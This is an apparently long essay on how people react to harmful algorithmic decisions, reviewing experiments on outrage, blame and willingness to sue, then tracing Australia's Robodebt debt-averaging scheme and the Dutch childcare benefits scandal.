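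The gap is too small to show up reliably in small samples. It was not statistically significant among the first 240 participants, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more. Five further studies, covering discrimination by race, age and gender, found gaps from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest gap came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. In that sample the gap was clear among men but only borderline among women, the group that the discrimination harmed. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the results to people whom an algorithm has wronged.

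To test whether motive causes the difference, Bigman and colleagues varied what participants knew about the algorithm's makers. They had 783 people in the United States and Canada read about a biased screener at Amazon and rate their outrage from 1 to 7. The harm to applicants was the same in every version of the story. Outrage averaged 5.85 when the screener was a person and 5.52 when it was a program whose makers the story did not mention. When the program came from a company run by men and known for treating women badly, outrage averaged 5.83, about the same as for the human screener. When it came from a company run by women that paid both sexes equally, outrage averaged 4.96.

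Perceived motive clearly matters, but another study found that raising it does not always raise anger. The researchers described the algorithm to some of the 737 participants as a tool and to others as something like a person, with its own tastes and opinions. The second group rated it as more prejudiced (60 against 46 out of 100) but was no angrier, as both groups averaged 52 for anger. The researchers suggest that people also find a humanlike machine easier to forgive.

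People's weaker outrage at algorithms does not seem to come from ignorance of how they work. Bigman and colleagues surveyed 155 technology workers at five Norwegian companies, who imagined that their own employer had used the biased screener. Their outrage averaged 6.16 out of 7 for the program and 6.60 for the person. The gap was largest among workers who said they knew a lot about AI and absent among those who said they knew little. Yet the workers were about equally keen in both cases for the company to apologise, carry out an audit and try to hire more women. A sample this small could easily miss a modest difference, but the result is an early sign that people can be less angry and still make the same demands.

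Companies also received less credit for doing well when they used an algorithm. When 211 participants compared two companies that ranked in the top 5% of their industry for gender equality, praise averaged 51 out of 100 for the company with a human screener and 42 for the one with an algorithm. When both companies discriminated, negative ratings were 60 for the company with the human and 54 for the one with the algorithm. This supports the explanation based on motive, since people give less credit as well as less blame when nobody seems to have intended the result.

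The last study asked 225 men about a lawsuit by the rejected women. On average, they rated the company's liability at 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had screened the applicants and 67 when a person had. This gap, 0.61 standard deviations, is larger than the gap in anger, but the question was about a type of claim under American civil rights law that requires proof of intent. Participants who doubted that an algorithm could intend anything were applying the test they had been given. A claimant appealing against a wrong benefit decision usually has to show only that it was wrong, without proving intent.

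### Where the deficit disappears

Participants in the studies above mostly rated their anger at the discriminatory act. Protests and lawsuits usually target an organisation, and the evidence for a deficit in anger at organisations is weaker. In one study, Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how angry they were with a company before and after revealing that its screening of applicants discriminated. Beforehand, anger averaged 24 for the company that used an algorithm and 11 for the one that used a specialist, because many people disliked the idea of a machine screening applicants. Afterwards, the averages were 65 and 60, a difference that was not statistically significant.

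The researchers stress that anger rose less in the algorithm group, by 41 points instead of 49. But total anger, which is what the company faces, was no lower. People who already object to automated decisions may start out angry enough to make up for the smaller increase. However, participants who compared two discriminating companies side by side judged the one with the algorithm a little less harshly.

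*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found the opposite about motive. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement is not between rival laboratories. The 2022 paper is weaker evidence than the eight studies because it is a short conference abstract that gives no scenarios or effect sizes. Its main result concerns perceived motive, while the results of the eight studies extend to anger and liability.

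Without the scenarios, any explanation for the reversal is a guess, but beliefs about where an algorithm's bias comes from could plausibly explain it. When Bigman and colleagues asked 183 people about a biased screening program, participants agreed about equally that it copied past decisions, that it reflected its programmers' views and that it made decisions independently. Because opinion is so unsettled, a few words in a story could shift perceived motive in either direction, as the description of the sexist company did. News coverage of a real system might have the same effect.

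### Blame for the people behind the machine

Anger at a machine puts pressure on an authority only if people also direct some of it at those who built or used the machine. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked 1,153 people in three studies how much they blamed an AI system, its designers and its users for a harmful decision. Participants blamed both designers and users heavily. They blamed designers more when the decision seemed unfair, and users more when it seemed harmful. How much they blamed the machine depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all, and little on how unfair or harmful the decision seemed. Participants who thought it did make sense blamed the machine about as much as the people involved.

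Lima and colleagues found that a simple explanation of an automated decision did not change how much participants blamed anyone. Blame of designers and users increased only when the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example by citing gender or race, and few authorities would send such an explanation. Explanations are commonly proposed as a way to let people hold someone responsible for automated decisions. An ordinary explanation may still help a claimant find the mistake and appeal, but it probably won't make the public angrier with the ministry.

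Officials may still hope that an algorithm will shield them from blame. Legal scholars have worried that a judge who releases a dangerous defendant could use a low risk score as an excuse, but would have no excuse after ignoring a high one. Two experiments on American samples, with hypotheses registered in advance, tested this concern. In the first, 2,765 people read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Depending on the version, the judge had decided alone, or had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

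Participants blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm's advice slightly more than one who had decided alone, by 9% of the scale. For a judge who had rejected the advice, the difference was 6%. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. Participants also blamed the algorithm when its advice was wrong, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. The differences in blame had no effect on whether people would vote for the judge. In the second experiment, with 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

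The second experiment also examined why participants reacted this way. Many thought a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgment. This view accounted for about two thirds of the extra blame, although the statistical method behind that estimate is open to dispute. Compared with people who trusted experts the least, those who trusted them the most blamed the judge about 33% more for rejecting the algorithm's advice and about 17% less for following it. An official who follows a model may therefore get some protection from blame among people who trust experts, but should not count on it with the public as a whole.

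The story made blame unusually easy to assign, because one judge had the final say and the victim was dead. When a department wrongly stops a family's benefit, responsibility may be spread among a minister, a contractor and a caseworker the family never meets. The experiments also covered only the release of a dangerous person, and not the jailing of someone who would have done no harm, because nobody can know what a jailed person would have done if free. Wrongful fraud flags are errors of this second kind, since they penalize people who did nothing wrong.

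Officials may also act as if an algorithm shields them from blame, even if voters would be no more forgiving. Albright, who studied bail decisions in Kentucky, found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if the decision turns out badly. If that is right, judges' fear of blame gives the algorithm influence over who goes to jail.

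### Willingness to sue

Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked a representative sample of 5,000 Americans about two stories for *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. In one, a well-qualified job applicant is rejected after a video interview. In the other, a state agency wrongly flags an eligible unemployed person's claim as possible fraud and refuses it. For each story separately, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to read that either an algorithm or human staff had made the decision. Respondents rated the fairness of the process and then imagined being the person affected.

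| | Job, algorithm | Job, human | Benefit, algorithm | Benefit, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the process unfair | 65.3% | 23.4% | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| *Of those, likely to:* | | | | |
| Complain or appeal | 48.5% | 46.0% | 87.2% | 79.8% |
| Join a class action | 48.0% | 41.7% | 61.1% | 55.8% |
| File a lawsuit | 24.6% | 27.5% | 43.4% | 41.0% |
| Take no action | 56.5% | 56.7% | 23.8% | 32.6% |

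Far more people thought the process was unfair when an algorithm was involved. Among people who thought it was unfair, willingness to act was similar for algorithms and humans, or a little higher for algorithms. The differences in class actions were statistically significant in both stories, as were the differences in complaints and inaction in the benefit story. The differences in lawsuits were not significant.

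The lower rows understate the contrast because they leave out everyone who thought the process was fair. If none of those people would complain, then 61% of all respondents who read about the benefit algorithm would complain or appeal, compared with 33% of those who read about human staff. For the job, the figures would be 32% and 11%. On this evidence, involving an algorithm considerably increases the number of potential complaints, mainly because it makes more people think something is wrong.

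This seems to contradict the outrage deficit, but the two sets of stories describe different wrongs. Bigman and colleagues told participants that the screener discriminated, while the RAND stories mention no bias. In RAND's benefit story, 72% of respondents said the algorithm's process would produce too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56% for the human process. Respondents did not consistently suspect one process of bias more than the other. Among people who thought the hiring process unfair, more suspected bias when humans had run it (73%) than when an algorithm had (63%).

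These results are consistent if people judge an algorithm's motives leniently and its competence strictly. A wrongful fraud flag is mostly a failure of competence, so the outrage deficit may matter less for it than for discrimination. The deficit could still matter when campaigners argue that a model's mistakes fall mainly on one group, because that raises the question of prejudice. This reading combines separate studies with different questions, and no experiment here has directly compared failures of competence with discrimination.

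Other answers in the survey come closer to fatalism. Reading about algorithms made people want more oversight but lowered confidence in both government and technology companies. Of the respondents who had read two stories about algorithms, 80% wanted more oversight of decisions by algorithms, compared with 57% of those who had read only about human decisions. Fewer than a quarter of all respondents had much confidence that government could make algorithms fair. However, respondents still said that they would appeal.

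Respondents only had to say they would object, and some of their answers are hard to take literally. In the job story, the shares of people likely to complain and likely to do nothing add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have chosen both. Respondents also knew that the claimant was eligible and that an algorithm had made the decision, which real claimants often do not know. The experiment suggests that people with this information are willing to object, but it cannot show how many would find the form, meet the deadline and pay for a lawyer.

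### From less anger to less action

Bigman and colleagues warn that if algorithms lower people's defences against injustice, discrimination could go unopposed. Their studies measured opposition only by asking the Norwegian workers what the company should do. Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026), in *When AI is sexist*, came closer to testing the warning. They had people in Türkiye and the United States read an invented news report about discrimination against women by either AI systems or "industry experts", or about an unrelated matter in agriculture. Participants then rated the threat to women and how likely they were to donate, attend a protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment.

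In both countries, discrimination by AI seemed less threatening to women than discrimination by people, but participants were no less willing to act, for example by signing a petition. This is weak evidence that lower alarm does not reduce pressure, because the reports about discrimination, including the one about human experts, did not make readers more willing to act than the report about agriculture did. Since the report about human experts had no such effect, the study had little chance of finding a smaller effect for AI.

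The study was also too small to rule out a smaller effect. The Turkish sample had 337 people divided among three groups. By a standard calculation, it would probably have detected a difference as large as the outrage gap of 0.42 standard deviations, but would have missed one half that size about two times in three. Akay and colleagues also measured perceived threat instead of anger, and asked about support for women's equality in general. Someone who ignores a petition for equal treatment might still sign one demanding that a particular employer stop using a particular program.

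All these participants read about other people or imagined themselves in a story. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv exposed more than 1,500 American online workers to actual decisions, in an experiment summarised in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*. The workers applied for a better-paid task, and either an algorithm or a named member of staff appeared to decide who got it, though the assignments were random. Workers who thought an algorithm had decided were less satisfied and put less effort into the job. More than a third of the workers used an optional feedback box, and three quarters of those had been disappointed by the decision.

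Several days later, workers who had dealt with the algorithm, even those it had turned down, were no more or less willing than the others to let algorithms decide matters such as parole and food aid. Only two dollars were at stake, and a person who loses a month's benefit might react differently. But the result suggests that people who readily complain about an algorithm's decision do not necessarily change their views on public policy.

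Information had more effect than personal experience. In the paid task, some workers read and rated experts' comments about the benefits or dangers of AI, while others read comments about fashion. The comments about AI changed workers' views on its use in government, including views they already held, and the change was still measurable days later. Campaigners and journalists who explain what an algorithm has done to many people may therefore do more to change opinion about such systems than people's own bad experiences do.

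## Australia's automated debt notices, 2015 to 2019 (Robodebt)

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had claimed welfare benefits, after a computer program calculated that it had overpaid them. The calculation was unlawful and often wrong, and the scheme became known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses in 2022 and 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, published a report of more than 990 pages on how the scheme began and why it lasted. Unlike the participants in most of the experiments, the people billed could not refuse the algorithm, and many had to decide what to do about a demand for thousands of dollars.

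### How averaging created debts

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, sets each payment according to what the recipient earned in that fortnight. In tax office records, an employer may report a whole year's pay as one sum. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of records for years. When they differed widely, an officer looked at the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

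Robodebt replaced most of that work. The overview of the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a plan to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from the three years to mid-2013. This was the main part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The program asked recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not, or if they agreed with the employer's total, it divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the full year. It then recalculated the benefit as if these averages were the person's real earnings.

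Suppose a student, Eva, works full time from July to December, earns $26,000 and claims no benefits. Her job ends in January, and for the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, recipients keep the full benefit on earnings up to $150 a fortnight and lose 50 cents of it for every dollar above that.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
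|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $75 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $425 |

The alleged debt is 13 × 0.5 × ($26,000 ÷ 26 − $150) = $5,525. Officials could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to $6,077.50, or 93.5% of the $6,500 in benefits that Eva properly received. If the employer had reported the job as running from July to December, the program would have divided $26,000 by 13, which gives her real fortnightly earnings, and found no debt.

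Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Whiteford (2021) points out in *Debt by design* that about a quarter of Australian employees, and half of casual workers, had pay that varied between pay periods. Students were especially exposed to errors because their study year does not match the tax year. Whiteford also wrote for Austaxpolicy that governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Averaging was most likely to produce false debts for the recipients who took up that work.

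The error in Robodebt was a choice, unlike the mistakes that any classifier makes when it sorts claims by risk. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that income averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. Officials left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Anyone who accepted a wrong Robodebt notice as an inevitable computer error would have been mistaken about the cause.

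### Silence counted as agreement

Officers had previously had to find evidence of a debt, but Robodebt required recipients to disprove debts based on work they had done up to five years earlier. The department's own website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had claimed benefits. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people towards a website that sometimes lost their information or stopped working.

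Many recipients never reached that stage. The department wrote to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. According to Whiteford, more than half of the reviews that led to a debt between 2016 and 2019 concerned people who no longer received any payment. Others logged on and confirmed the correct yearly total without being warned that the program would average it, which produced a debt.

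Officials knew from a 2015 trial with 1,000 people that 58% of those who received a letter did not reply, The Canberra Times reported from the hearings. Jason Ryman, then a director in the compliance branch, wrote in an email that people who chose not to make contact were presumably satisfied with the information in the letter. He admitted to the commission that there could have been other reasons, including that the letter had never arrived. Ryman inferred acceptance from behaviour, as Starr did with accident records. His inference mattered because the program could raise a debt when someone did not reply.

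The legal scholar Darren O'Donovan wrote in The New Daily's *‘Rushed and disastrous’* that the hearings had revealed a budget that assumed most people would give up. The Royal Commission's conclusions about the trial are more cautious. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the finding that, if the trial results held at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews would end in a debt that was probably inaccurate. Applied to the original 866,857 discrepancies, that is about 520,000 reviews. The commission's overview adds that officials could reasonably have expected a majority of recipients to face automatic averaging. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, but that is different from budgeting for people not to respond.

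The testimony is also mixed on whether the department planned to exploit people's silence. Holmes put to Ryman the "cynical view" that the department went ahead because the trial showed that more than half of people would not respond, and Ryman denied it. Karen Harfield, who managed customer compliance, testified that she learned around September 2016 that averaging was affecting more people than the department had intended (The New Daily, 2022). Both officials had reason to deny such a plan. The evidence does show that the department had a warning before it launched the scheme nationally and launched it anyway. By 27 January 2017, the program had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had processed.

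### Paying, appealing and giving up

*Accountability and justice*, the final report of a Senate inquiry, put the total at $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 (88%) repaid almost $752 million (43% of the total). These figures are weak evidence of how many people accepted the debt, because the department often took the money itself. It could withhold part of a current recipient's benefit if the person had not agreed to a repayment plan within 28 days, and it could seize a former recipient's tax refund or savings. The New Daily's *Robodebt victims urge action on royal commission report* (2023) reports that a debt collection agency took $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account.

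Some people who paid voluntarily may have believed they owed the money. Ministers defended the scheme in public for years. One of them, Stuart Robert, said that 92% of the debts were correct, and later admitted under oath to a "massive personal misgiving" about whether the scheme was lawful. This account comes from *Robodebt a 'stain on Australia's soul'*, a Department of Social Services article by a minister in the government that replaced Robert's. The notices did not explain how the program had calculated the debt, so recipients had little to check. Nobody counted how many trusted the figure, but those who did would be better described as uninformed than as fatalistic.

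Shame was another reason to pay and keep quiet. Holmes concluded that the scheme made many people "feel like criminals", and recommended that Centrelink avoid language that adds to the stigma of receiving help. A person who feels accused may not want to ask a former employer for proof, or to discuss the letter with friends who had also received one. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them, and found that their deaths had not led officials to review the scheme as a whole.

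Many recipients tried to object. *Beyond Robodebt* (Victoria Legal Aid, 2023) reports more than 8,000 calls to the organisation's dedicated Robodebt line. In Victoria Legal Aid's 2019 client survey, 78% reported trouble dealing with Centrelink about the debt. These clients had already looked for a lawyer, so the survey leaves out people who resolved the problem easily and people who never sought help. Some clients received no reply or no information about how Centrelink had calculated the debt, and the agency sometimes kept collecting during a review. Staff told some recipients to borrow or use a credit card, according to testimony in The Canberra Times. Matthew Thompson, who had to search for old payslips, told the commission that dealing with Centrelink was "a full-time job", The New Daily (2023) reported.

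*There were Robodebt winners, but others are still losing* (Pascoe, 2023) describes the case of Cathy, a student who received an unexplained demand for more than $6,000 in early 2018. Her mother, Maria, who had two degrees, noticed that Centrelink had recorded Cathy as working for an employer before she started there. After several calls the debt fell to about $4,000, and a formal review reduced it to $3,000. More than a year after the first notice, Maria decided to go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. By her account, a solicitor from the tribunal rang and told her "you haven't a hope, no one wins". The family gave in, and Cathy began to pay $40 a week.

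Each objection had reduced the bill, so Maria had good reason to think objecting worked until someone with apparent authority told her it did not. Pascoe knows the family and tells only their side. "No one wins" was false of Robodebt in general, though Cathy might still have lost. The government continued to pursue the balance after it had refunded averaged debts, which suggests that her remaining debt rested on other evidence.

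### Protest, and rulings that nobody could read

Some recipients had been winning at the tribunal since at least 2017, when members set aside a number of debts, ruling that averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, did so in five decisions between April and September of that year. The government did not renew his appointment that September, but Whiteford's chronology does not show that the decisions were the reason.

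The department followed the tribunal's orders in each individual case but otherwise ignored them. If it disagreed, it could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal to settle the point. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, so few people learned that anybody had won. In Witte's model, people act on a threat only if they see some sign that a response works, and most recipients saw no such sign. Recipients who believed that appeals were hopeless were being reasonable, given what the department and the tribunal had let the public see.

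Public protest against the debt notices spread on Twitter from 26 December 2016 under the hashtag #NotMyDebt, and activists set up a website that collected 1,231 stories from recipients. Researchers who followed the campaign from the start reported in The Conversation that about 100 Twitter accounts produced around half of the early posts, and some 10,000 others responded to them. From early 2019 a second group, sympathetic to the opposition Labor party, joined in, followed by a third that blamed the government's policies more broadly. The website's stories represent fewer than three in every thousand people charged, so the pressure came from a small number of persistent people, many of whom spoke for others.

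The campaign had quick effects. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and an independent member of parliament, Andrew Wilkie, had received more than 100 complaints. The Senate opened an inquiry, as did the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. DHS paused the online system while it made improvements, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). A version with clearer letters followed in February, but the system still used averaging. In May 2017 the government's budget extended the data-matching to 2022.

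Officials and ministers had worked to contain the protest. When a Centrelink employee told a journalist about incorrect debts, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, took less than 15 minutes to dictate a reply that did not address them. The department released private information about some of the recipients who had spoken publicly, which gave others a reason to stay silent. Senior officials falsely told the Ombudsman that they had changed the scheme to meet the legal objections of 2014. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 found that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers quoted it to critics for the next two years.

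Errors in Robodebt led people to object, sometimes to their own detriment, but those with the power to change the scheme chose not to listen. More confidence among recipients would not have changed that.

### The lawsuits that ended averaging

In 2018 one tribunal ruling and an article by Carney reached the Department of Social Services and prompted it to consult a private law firm. That August the department received the firm's draft advice that averaging employers' figures could not determine a person's entitlement. It never asked for a final version or acted on the advice. At the hearings, Holmes described the official response to doubts about legality as "hunker down and wait to be sued", according to InDaily's *Robodebt victims had 'ice cube's chance in hell' with Centrelink* (2023).

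Victoria Legal Aid concluded early on that the scheme was unlawful. After its advocacy failed, it looked for a case that would force a court to rule. In February 2019 it applied to the Federal Court on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse and former student with a debt of over $3,700. Within a week Centrelink cut the debt to about $600. Soon afterwards it accepted Masterton's original declarations and reduced the debt to zero, which left the court with no dispute to decide.

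The next applicant, Deanna Amato, had learned of her debt of just over $3,200 when the government took her tax refund of about $1,700. After she sued, Centrelink asked her employers for their records, as officers had done before Robodebt, and the debt fell to $1.48. Centrelink later dropped the rest but refused to pay interest on the money it had taken, so the case continued. Amato told the Royal Commission that she had been very scared, according to Riotact. On 27 November 2019 the court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaged tax data could not by itself establish a debt.

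By then the government had officially stopped relying on averaging alone. The Masterton case had led government lawyers to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September that averaging could not prove a debt unless a person's income was steady. That advice led the government to settle Amato's case, and on 19 November the minister, Robert, announced the change. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department's secretary, Ms Leon, had taken steps to end the scheme before Robert did.

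The most direct cause of the end of averaging was a pair of lawsuits brought by two of the more than 400,000 people affected. A class action, in which one case settles the claims of a whole group, began on the day of the announcement, so it cannot have caused the decision, although the opposition had announced its support for such an action in September. The class action did lead to refunds. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the main claim, and the government then promised to repay the averaged debts. Labor won the election of May 2022 and set up the Royal Commission that August, nearly three years after averaging had stopped. The commission came too late to end the scheme, but it explained how the scheme had worked and named those responsible.

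The contribution of #NotMyDebt is harder to judge. The researchers credit activists with much of the pressure for the Royal Commission, and Holmes thanked those who had followed the story on Twitter. Publicity may also have sent people to legal aid, where calls rose sharply in early 2017 and lawyers eventually found clients willing to sue. But the first court application came two years after the height of the protest, and the government withstood all other pressure in the meantime. A claimant who concluded in 2018 that nothing would change the scheme would have been right about complaints and protest but wrong about litigation.

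The class action also did not require most recipients to have any confidence. They were members unless they chose to leave, and the court required Centrelink to tell them how to do so. Someone who had thrown the notice away, paid out of shame or never understood the debt could still receive a refund. An opt-out class action lets people skip the steps between noticing an error and objecting to it, provided that a few others complete them.

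### Refunds, findings and reform by 2026

The settlement of November 2020 provided for $721 million in refunds to 373,000 people, $112 million in compensation and $398 million in cancelled debts. The Royal Commission later put the refunds at $746 million for 381,000 people, and the debts the government had wiped out at $1.751 billion. The $1.751 billion probably includes debts people had already repaid, since the Senate inquiry's total for all the illegitimate debts was about the same. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* reports that 54% of compensation recipients received less than $300 and a quarter less than $50. The commission estimated that the scheme cost $971 million to run and wind back, and lost the government $565 million overall.

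A court approved the settlement of a second class action in June 2026, bringing the total cost to the government to more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people are due to share in the settlement, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September parliament passed a law to protect the payments from tax and income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). By then the company that financed the case had appealed over the payout, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

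Holmes had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in 2026. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading DSS officers while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed DHS. Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution as a result, because their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal court.

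The promised rules for automated decisions are less certain. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, people would have a clear route to a review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the algorithms. The commission also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted all the recommendations, fully or in principle, but this does not oblige it to pass a law.

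In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had carried out the reforms to the budget process and to how agencies answer the Ombudsman. Its report did not mention a framework for automated decisions, though the inquiry was about six people's conduct, not technology. ANU Policy Brief's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* argues that the recommendations cannot prevent a repeat unless the government also changes how it budgets, because the demand for savings produced the scheme.

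### Fatalism or exhaustion

To the department, people who had always thought resistance pointless would have looked the same as people who gave up after resisting for a year, because both ended up paying without objecting. Most of the people whose stories are known appear to have been in the second group. Recipients searched for payslips, rebuilt online accounts and waited in telephone queues, which people who expect nothing rarely do. Rowan McRae of Victoria Legal Aid told the Royal Commission that some clients had given up even with a lawyer's help. Maria said that the process had worn her out but never frightened her, and that she did not know how people in a weaker position coped.

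These accounts come from people who contacted a lawyer, a journalist or the commission, and such people are probably less fatalistic than average. Recipients who decided they could not fight the government and paid had little reason to come forward. The 58% who did not answer in the trial must include some people like that, along with others who had moved house, had not understood the letter or thought their dealings with Centrelink were over. The department never asked them why they had not answered.

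Exhaustion could also turn into fatalism. One client of Victoria Legal Aid, who was homeless when Centrelink cut her payments, described having "no power, no control and no ability to fight back". Her belief came from her experience and described it accurately, but it was a belief about Centrelink. The recipients who testified complained that no one there would correct the error, and did not generally complain that computers are bound to make mistakes. They would hardly have spent months looking for payslips if they had thought the figure could not be corrected.

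Robodebt put some people off the benefits system altogether. Sandra Bevan, a single mother of four who had reported her income correctly, told the commission that she had sworn never to claim benefits again. Other witnesses described people who refused to deal with Centrelink even when they were entitled to payments. When people stop claiming, the government saves the money it would have paid them, and some of those most likely to recognise a similar error in a later program are no longer there to complain about it.

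Others were angry enough to act even without much hope. Thompson's debt had been cut to zero by August 2020, so he had nothing to gain, but he decided to testify after a sleepless night thinking about Morrison's appearance before the commission. He told Holmes that powerful people always seem able to take advantage of vulnerable ones, however many royal commissions there are. He hoped this one could change that, but Holmes replied that she could not promise it would.

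## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Like Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal began with a government demanding money back from people who had mostly claimed in good faith. The tax authority sent these demands to tens of thousands of parents, often for tens of thousands of euros, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Campaigners often cite the scandal as an example of harm by algorithm, because the authority used a machine learning model to help choose which applications to check. But parents did not know about the model, and the rule that ruined many of them was older than the model. The case is therefore limited evidence of how people react to algorithmic error.

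### How officials selected and punished parents

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. About 583,000 households received it when the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), investigated. Parents get the money in advance, based on their own estimate of their income, and the tax authority works out the final amount later. In the early years it sometimes checked a claim five years after paying it.

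In spring 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected Dutch housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. Ministers promised more checks before payment. From April 2013 to November 2019 the tax authority ran a risk model every month on new and changed applications for childcare and housing benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the developers chose several dozen risk factors by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. Each factor that applied added points to a score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why they had scored high.

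One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The AP concluded in July 2020 that this was discriminatory. It was also unnecessary, because less intrusive methods were available. The government acknowledged this in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

Officials also targeted people without using the model. A fraud team set up in 2013 looked for dishonest childcare agencies, and the benefits office then stopped payments to whole groups of the agencies' customers. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report that brought down the cabinet, describes one such case, CAF 11. Officials pursued the parents even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency. According to Amnesty, officials in another case investigated all 6,047 applicants of Ghanaian nationality after an alert about 120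 to 150 people of that nationality.

Senior officials described the group checks as an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, so they expected about one parent in five to be innocent, though they had no data to support the ratio. In 2015 they noted that politicians should be involved in this "dilemma", but the note stayed on a list of action points for a long time and then disappeared. This looks like tolerance of error, but it was based on a guess, and the parents who were harmed knew nothing about it.

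Once officials had opened a file, a missing signature or a parent's failure to pay their full share of the costs could be enough to reduce the whole year's benefit to zero. Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €12,000 a year. At the rates Amnesty gives, a family on a very low income gets back 96% of this and a family on a high income gets back 33.3%. If each leaves €100 of its own share unpaid, the first could lose €11,520 in benefits and the second €3,996.

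| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Repayment if the benefit fell in proportion | €96 | €33.30 |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Monthly payment over two years | €480 | €166.50 |

The poorer family's own share of the costs was €480 for the whole year, and it now owes that much every month.

Parents who could not afford this could normally ask for a repayment plan based on their means, but not if officials accused them of malice or gross negligence. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received that label from 2012 to 2019. A later random check found the label unjustified by present-day standards in 94% of cases. During some periods officials applied it automatically to debts above a set amount, so poorer families, who received larger benefits, were more likely to be labelled. The office also had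 a financial reason to be strict, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments.

### How much of the harm came from the algorithm

The model influenced whom officials checked, but it did not set the penalty for a missing signature or refuse anyone a payment plan. The all-or-nothing rule dates from 2009, four years before the model. That year, the government's own lawyer advised that officials could reduce the benefit in proportion and should assess each case on its merits. The lawyer said the stricter reading could also be argued, and the tax authority chose it. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, then upheld it for years.

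Parliament was also partly responsible. It had passed the benefits law in 2005 without a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet had argued that the benefits office should run like a machine and that exceptions would get in its way. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a second parliamentary inquiry, blamed wrong political choices, including the missing clause and an unclear article on repayment.

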